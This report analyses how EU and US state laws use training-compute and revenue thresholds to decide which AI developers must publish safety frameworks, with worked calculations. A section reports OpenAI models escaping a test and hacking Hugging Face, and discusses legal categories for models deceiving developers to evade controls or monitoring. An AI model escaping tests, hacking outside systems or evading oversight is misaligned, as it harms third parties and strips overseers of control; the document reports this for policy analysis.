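# AI developers left outside mandatory safety framework laws by compute and revenue thresholds

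## How a law decides which AI developers must publish a safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The leading companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have since made this mandatory for some developers, but it remains voluntary for the rest. Whether a developer is covered depends mostly on how much computation went into training a model and, under the American laws, how much money the developer earns.

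### What the document contains

The three states share one definition of a framework, which California wrote first, in SB 53. The enacted text, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

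SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address. The central topics form a procedure in which the developer sets thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards based on the results, and reviews both the results and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The other topics are the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, updates to the framework, and the risks of the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

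California lets each company decide which safeguards to adopt. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that once a company has written down its methods, it has to follow them. This is the main practical difference between a mandatory framework and a voluntary one, which a company can weaken or withdraw at will.

### From voluntary practice to four laws

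Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. California's first attempt to legislate, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the narrower SB 53 followed a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts this history. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators wrote that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

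The EU's AI Act came first. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The chapter requires providers of "systemic-risk" models to assess and mitigate those risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and it is this code that calls for a written framework. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor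 signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. That act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

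As of early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force, so a developer that has not published a safety framework cannot yet be in breach of the New York or Illinois acts.

### Measuring the size of a training run

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, as it processes a very large body of data. The arithmetic this requires is mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole process. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is a rate per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26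 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their top speed during training.

For most language models a developer can estimate the total in advance with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers cut the training text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the two passes the computer makes through the network for each token. The forward pass produces a prediction, and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and it takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

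Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures that Meta published for its Llama 3.1 405B in 2024:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the California threshold of 10^26. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a frontier model. A model trained on the same text would reach the EU threshold at about 107 billion parameters and the California threshold at about 1.07 trillion.

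The rule is only an approximation. For models that route each token through just part of the network, the developer should count only the parameters active for that token. The rule also covers only the main training run, whereas the state laws and the EU also count later stages such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure compute, though they think the exact method matters little while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. A 20% error would not affect whether the model in the example crosses the compute threshold, but it could for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

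### Testing the model and testing the company

The EU classifies providers by their models alone, so low income does not take a provider out of the systemic-risk class. The three states use both a compute test for the model and a revenue test for the company behind it, and only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework. Their laws define a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

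| | Earned more than $500 million last year | Earned $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained or begun a model above 10^26 operations | Framework and all other duties | Lighter duties, no framework |
| Has trained nothing above 10^26 operations | No duty | No duty |

A developer must publish a safety framework only if it meets both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue condition can only narrow the group that the compute condition covers. Meta earns many times the $500 million a year required, but if its 405-billion-parameter model were the largest it had ever trained, it would owe no framework in any of the three states because it would fall below the compute threshold. A start-up that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model but had only $40 million in sales would also be exempt, because its revenue would be too low. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited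 outside estimates that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

California's legislators narrowed the law on purpose, and wrote in their findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

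### Four ways of being outside

People often use the word "exempt" for four situations that leave a developer with quite different obligations.

A developer has *no duty at all* under the state laws if it has never begun a training run above the compute threshold, whatever it earns. An express exclusion has the same result. For instance, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

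A developer with *lighter duties only* has crossed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. It does not have to publish a safety framework, but it must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, with details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear how enforceable these duties are, because the main penalty clauses in New York's act and in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, name only large frontier developers.

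A company that must publish a framework can still have models that the framework does not cover. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to apply to its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company can leave a smaller model out, even if that model is good enough to compete with last year's best. California encourages but does not require incident reports about such models.

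Last, a developer may be *beyond the law's territorial reach*. New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that trains and sells its models elsewhere is not covered, although on its face the clause does cover a foreign model that somebody else runs in New York. The exclusion will hardly matter for American companies, because Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers of the most advanced models to operate in all three states and nationwide, which makes the shared template a national standard in practice.

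A developer can fall outside a law for more than one of these reasons, so changing one criterion may not bring it in. If a foreign company has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations and has no presence in New York, lowering the compute threshold would still not require it to publish anything there.

### Why legislators use an imperfect number

A threshold can be over-inclusive, catching developers whose models pose little danger, or under-inclusive, missing a developer or model that poses the risk the law is aimed at. The second error is called a coverage gap. Heim and Koessler observe that a low threshold may include too much and a high one too little, and that nobody knows with much confidence how risk varies with training compute. The 405-billion-parameter model falls between the American and European thresholds, so one of them must misclassify it. Either the model is dangerous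 and the American threshold leaves a coverage gap, or it is harmless and the European threshold burdens its developer unnecessarily.

Singer and Phillips-Robins give DeepSeek as an example of under-inclusion. The latest models from this Chinese developer in October 2025 fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to jailbreaking (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example shows that a model below the threshold can have weak safeguards. Whether it could contribute to a catastrophe as the law defines one also depends on what it can do once the safeguards fail, which has to be measured separately.

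It would be more direct to bind developers whose models are found to have dangerous capabilities, but a model must be at least partly trained before it can be tested, and even then the tests may miss things. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release, and treats training compute as one of several approximations of them. Requiring a framework only after a bad test result would also be circular, because the framework is where a developer explains how it will test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would have to run the tests before it had any obligation to plan them.

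Training compute avoids this, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release. Heim and Koessler add that it costs little to measure, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the line will generally get a weaker model. California's SB 53 includes similar criteria. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

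Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. For this reason among others, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter that identifies models deserving scrutiny, with closer tests determining the safeguards. SB 53 follows that pattern for the developers it covers. Compute helps determine who must write a framework, and the capability thresholds in the framework then guide what the developer does. If the filter misses a model that deserves scrutiny, the state laws have no other way to cover it. In the EU, *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold.

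Revenue, like compute, is convenient to use as a threshold, since a company knows last year's income when the new year begins. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but it indicates whether the company can afford to comply, and SB 53 accordingly describes the large developers as "well-resourced". Yet Heim and Koessler count protecting small companies among the merits of compute thresholds too, because big training runs are expensive and a high threshold already excludes companies that can't afford them. Adding a revenue test changes the outcome only for a developer that could pay for more than 10^26 operations and still earned $500 million or less the year before. Some of those developers will be short of money after paying for training, but others will have raised billions from investors and not yet begun to sell anything.

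## The training-compute test in US state laws

### What the definition counts

California's compute test links two definitions, one of a model and one of a developer. The enacted text archived by AGORA defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must have broad training data, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a model built only to predict protein shapes would probably fall outside the law, however much compute its training took.

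The words "integer or floating-point" mean that the law counts every operation the same, whatever the format of the numbers. Developers can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which chips process more slowly. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, puts the usual speedup at a factor of two, and at 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A developer that switches to the shorter format will therefore cross the threshold at a lower cost.

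The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model. If the developer later trains the same model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model, even though no single stage exceeded the threshold of 10^26.

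SB 53 is less clear about whether the total includes compute used for the many small experiments before a large run, for runs that developers sometimes abandon and restart, or for generating training text with existing models. The law mentions none of these uses, but its list of what to count begins with "shall include", so the list may not be complete. Two honest developers could therefore reach different totals for the same model, though this matters only if the totals fall on opposite sides of 10^26.

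Computation after training doesn't count toward the threshold. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. This takes a lot of computation, but it happens when the model is used, not when it is trained, so a developer can improve a model's results this way without moving it closer to the threshold.

The second definition covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to qualify. It includes intended use because a developer could otherwise train a huge model for months before reaching 10^26 operations and coming under the law. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, while one that plans 8 × 10^25 does not, unless it later decides to extend the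 run past the threshold. Outsiders will seldom know how much computing power a company planned to use.

Frontier developer status also doesn't expire. A company that trained one model above the compute threshold in 2025, and only smaller ones since, is still a frontier developer. But most of its duties, including the safety framework, apply only to its frontier models.

### New York and Illinois

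The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a narrower test. It applied to models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor and legislators then replaced much of the text with California's. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match those in SB 53 almost word for word, including the rule on later training and the phrase "trained, or initiated the training of".

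Illinois uses the same compute threshold. Its act also imposes duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and heavier ones on large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". A developer therefore has to calculate its training compute only one way, and any weakness in California's definition now affects all three states.

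The states differ more in how they keep the definition up to date. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 for ensuring that the term "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". New York gives the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to update compute thresholds as the technology changes, but neither agency can do this itself, because changing the threshold takes a new law in both states.

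### Where the number came from

The 10^26 threshold goes back to an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase the states later copied. This threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

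By then, the Biden administration had used the number again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, to identify the models it wanted to control (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's vetoed SB 1047 had also used it, together with a cost test of $100 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The bill also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Under the final version, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. SB 53 kept the number but dropped the cost test and the agency's power to change the number.

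SB 53's author explained the compute threshold in a statement included in a California Legislature analysis. According to the statement, the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and these companies "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" to train the most advanced models. By this reasoning, the threshold was a proxy for high spending and a leading position. Compute was plausibly linked to both in 2023, but either link can weaken as training methods improve.

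### The argument that a fixed line drifts

The case against a fixed number has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability.
2. The danger that the laws address depends on what a model can do, not on how many operations went into it.
3. The number in the statute stays the same.
4. So models that are capable enough to be dangerous will eventually come in below the line.

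The statutes themselves support the claim about danger, since they define catastrophic risk by what a model does, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and by the harm that results. The number stays the same unless legislators act. That leaves the falling cost of capability, and here the rate matters. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is:

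compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

| Years later | Sixfold gain each year | Threefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as estimated, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25, the European threshold, after about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop will take about 25 months. An error in the estimate would therefore affect when the problem arises more than whether it does.

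The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho and colleagues built a statistical model that uses the tests different models have in common to place every AI model and benchmark on one scale. The method does not assume that capability grows with time or compute. Researchers can then estimate how much less compute a later model used to reach the same point on the scale.

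This estimate of the efficiency gain relies on benchmark scores, which do not measure dangerous capability. A model can improve at test questions faster than at the kinds of help that worry legislators. The estimate also requires a compute figure for each model, and outsiders can only guess that figure for many leading models. If their guesses are too high for recent models, the true efficiency gain is larger than estimated.

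Some improvements work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that routes each token through only part of the network might save a tenth of the compute in a small run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, a yearly rate measured among the largest models will not hold for much smaller ones. The step from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 is then fairly reliable, because both are large runs, but the three-year figure of 4.6 × 10^23 is much less reliable.

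### Whether the largest runs keep pace

So far the argument shows only that some capable models will fall below the compute threshold. These could all come from developers a year or two behind, while the leaders keep training larger models and stay well above it. The leaders would fall below it too only if their training runs stopped growing or grew slowly.

Until recently, the evidence suggested that training compute would keep growing quickly. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that it was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a successor to that year's Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 operations within twelve months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have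 been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, projected how many models will pass various compute thresholds and concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number manageable but exempt more of the efficient models that concern critics of a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold can cover too many large, mediocre models while also missing smaller, better ones.

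But a company's total computing capacity is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Developers also need chips to serve their users and to test new methods, and those tests produce the efficiency gains that make large runs less necessary. There are signs that this matters more than it used to. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change came in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. This evidence is indirect, but more direct evidence came in December 2026 from one of the leading developers.

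### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some models had used far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish added that a rule that relies on this number alone may miss highly capable models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25.

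Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training that SB 53 counts, such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN reports. The figures are therefore close to the total that the statute calls for. It is still uncertain how Anthropic treats a model built on an earlier one, for which the law would add the new training to the old.

At least one leading developer has trained frontier-advancing models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the assumption that a leading model needs more than that was false by 2026. A company that trained only models like these would not be a frontier developer under any of the three state laws, even if it earned billions. This is better evidence for the drift argument than any projection, because it doesn't depend on a rate of efficiency gain or on guesses about hardware.

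Anthropic itself could still be covered by the laws. "Most" leaves room for some models above the line, and one is enough, since the definition covers anyone who *has trained* a frontier model, even one that was never released. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with training having used more than 10^26 operations for the company's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so this is a guess.

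SB 53 does not require Anthropic to cover models below the training-compute threshold in its safety framework, publish transparency reports on them or report their critical safety incidents. Anthropic may do all of this voluntarily, but SB 53 was meant to end the reliance on voluntary action.

The disclosure also does not show how common such models are. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other companies' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is right, its competitors may still need more than 10^26 operations to train a comparable model, and the threshold would work better for them than for Anthropic. But efficient methods tend to spread, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

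### How many models are above the line

Published counts of models trained with more than 10^26 operations differ. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. Crowell & Moring count "only a handful" of models above it. Singer and Phillips-Robins had cited similar estimates in October 2025.

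Brookings's explanation that current models are several orders of magnitude below the threshold can't be right. That would put them below about 10^24 operations, but Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was already within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. This doesn't prove that any later model crossed it, but it makes it much more plausible that a few have than that none have.

No one outside the companies can determine a model's training compute with certainty, because AI laboratories usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. The transparency report that SB 53 requires need not state it. Outsiders have to infer it from clues such as the model's price and speed, and a small change in their assumptions can move the estimate across the threshold.

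Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is a good example. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure, the revised guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
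| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The model is at three times the threshold using the earlier figures but below it using the revised ones, at least before reinforcement learning. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's larger models. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos has perhaps 800 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per parameter, its training would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither the parameter count nor the token ratio comes from Anthropic.

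Model counts also depend on what is included. Epoch AI warns that its projections are probably too low as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because it tracks notable models, and models trained with less compute are less likely to qualify as notable or to have public documentation. Counting every updated version as a new model also gives a higher number than counting families of models.

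Crowell & Moring cite analysts who expect about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. These forecasts depend on how fast developers enlarge their training runs. If other companies can do what Anthropic did in 2026, fewer models than forecast may exceed 10^26, and a low count would no longer mean that few models are highly capable.

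From 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the new office must publish a list of those that have filed. The list should show which large companies accept that they have crossed the compute threshold, but it will not name their models or include developers below the revenue threshold.

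### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish has since said that relying on the compute threshold alone left the incident outside regulation. But "reporting threshold" could equally refer to the kind of incident a developer must report, and the text of SB 53 suggests that this was the larger obstacle.

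A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

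A break-in that injures nobody does not fit the descriptions that require death or injury. To count as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, it would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception is the only one that could cover an incident like this, and it requires the model to have deceived OpenAI itself, not just the company it broke into. The clause also excludes behaviour that appears during an evaluation designed to bring it out, so whether it applies depends partly on the purpose of the test.

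Every item on the list also requires a frontier model, so the compute line is a separate obstacle. Whether it mattered here depends on the training compute of the models involved, which outsiders don't know. If the models were above 10^26, the compute line excluded nothing and the definition of an incident was the only reason for the result. If they were below it, a lower line would have made the incident reportable only if the incident also met the conditions on deception. That is possible, but it is the narrowest of the cases.

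The reaction in California fits this reading. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that it had been a mistake to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. But SB 1047 would have applied the same compute threshold in 2026 and added a cost test, so it would not have covered any model too small for SB 53 and could have helped only through its other provisions. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

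McCandlish's point is stronger for prevention than for reporting. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its frontier models internally, even if no injury or damage has occurred. If the OpenAI models were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, OpenAI had no legal duty to cover them in its framework, solely because of the compute threshold.

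## The revenue test in US state laws

### What counts as revenue

The revenue test determines which frontier developers count as large and so must publish a safety framework. Under the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois define the test in almost the same words.

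Gross revenue is what a company earns from its business before subtracting costs, so a company that takes in $600 million and loses $2 billion still meets the revenue test. Investments and loans are not revenue, so a company could raise $5 billion, spend $1 billion of it on chips and staff, and still have no gross revenue. SB 53 doesn't define the term, so it is somewhat unclear whether donations and research grants count.

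The test counts all of a company's revenue, whether it comes from AI, phones or advertising. Sales outside the state appear to count too, because the definition has no geographic limit. The test uses the calendar year, even if the company's financial year is different.

The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, it will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the revenue test will gradually cover smaller companies. The compute test, by contrast, leaves out increasingly capable models each year.

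### When an investor's revenue counts

SB 53 defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. The definition covers a developer's parent company, its subsidiaries and any other company with the same controlling owner.

Suppose a start-up trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold $40 million of services last year. If a company with $10 billion in revenue owns 60% of the start-up's voting shares, their combined revenue is $10.04 billion and the start-up is a large frontier developer. If that company owns 15% and has no other power over the start-up, only the start-up's $40 million counts. If one person controls both the start-up and a car maker, the car maker's revenue also counts, even if neither company owns any part of the other.

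The cases in between are harder, because none of the three laws defines control. Federal securities rules use nearly the same phrase and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. If a court adopted that definition, an investor with 40% of a developer's shares and the right to appoint most of its board would probably count as controlling it, while a cloud provider that supplies all of the developer's chips but has no say over its management probably would not.

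If a large company buys a small developer in March, the most natural reading of the revenue test is that the buyer's revenue for the previous year counts immediately. But a lawyer could argue that only the revenue of companies that were already affiliates in that year should count.

New York's amended act will require a privately held large frontier developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, according to the New York State Senate text. The list will give regulators some help in identifying owners, but only developers above the revenue threshold must file it. A developer that wrongly leaves out its parent's revenue and concludes that it is below the threshold will not file the document that could reveal the mistake.

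### From no revenue test to $500 million

SB 53 had no revenue test until July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for a hearing on 16 July. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee's amendments added a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee noted that Anthropic had mentioned the same figure in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing.

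After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate these models. The group warned that training compute was an imperfect basis for deciding which developers to cover, and the committee also justified the revenue test as a response to that warning. But the group had recommended compute as a first filter, to find developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. The revenue test removes some of those developers without any closer scrutiny of their models.

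The July draft counted only the developer's own revenue. A rich parent company could have escaped the test by keeping its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales. The final version prevents this by also counting affiliates' revenue.

The revenue threshold rose to $500 million in September. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It gives no calculation for the new figure. The other changes include dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to revise the definition of a covered developer.

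Lawmakers also split developers into two tiers. Under the July amendments, a developer below the revenue line would have had no duties at all. The final act gives it lighter ones, so the September changes relaxed the rules for some developers and tightened them for others:

| Last year's revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | No duties | Lighter duties |
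| More than $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties |

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York then replaced a test based on spending with the $500 million figure, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in 2026.

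### Tests based on training cost

A training-cost test measures what a developer spends on a model, so it can cover a company before it has any customers. SB 1047 set such a test at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

New York's first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), similarly defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so training one met both conditions. The act set the figure at $5 million for models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one.

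Cooley describes the $5 million figure as applying to any single frontier model. That matches an earlier draft, which a reader quotes in the comments on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, but not the version that passed. The earlier draft also had a clause on anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer. Without it, the version that passed applied only once a developer had trained a frontier model, which was still early enough to require a safety protocol before release.

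The cost of a training run under these tests is roughly:

compute cost = (total operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

If a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 67 million chip-hours and costs $133 million. On a new chip that does three times as much work for the same price, the same run costs $44 million and falls below the $100 million line. A fixed cost test therefore exempts larger training runs as chips improve, even if training methods stay the same. New York's version also left out a lot of spending because it counted only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

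The two kinds of test can give opposite results for developers that have both crossed 10^26 operations:

| | Cost of training run | Revenue last year | Cost test ($100 million) | Revenue test ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company | $300 million | $40 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Established company | $90 million | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered |

When New York replaced its cost test with the revenue test, it gained developers like the second company and lost those like the first.

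### The time lag

Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can be well above $500 million a year before it has to publish a framework. Suppose a company with no other income trains a frontier model and starts selling access to it on 1 July 2026, for a steady $80 million a month:

- 2026: 6 × $80 million = $480 million
- 2027: 12 × $80 million = $960 million

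Throughout 2027, the test uses the company's 2026 revenue of $480 million, so the company is not yet a large frontier developer. Its 2027 sales pass $500 million in July, but this has no effect until 1 January 2028, when the company has been selling its model for 18 months. If it had started selling a month earlier, it would have earned $560 million in 2026 and been required to have a framework from 1 January 2027, a year sooner.

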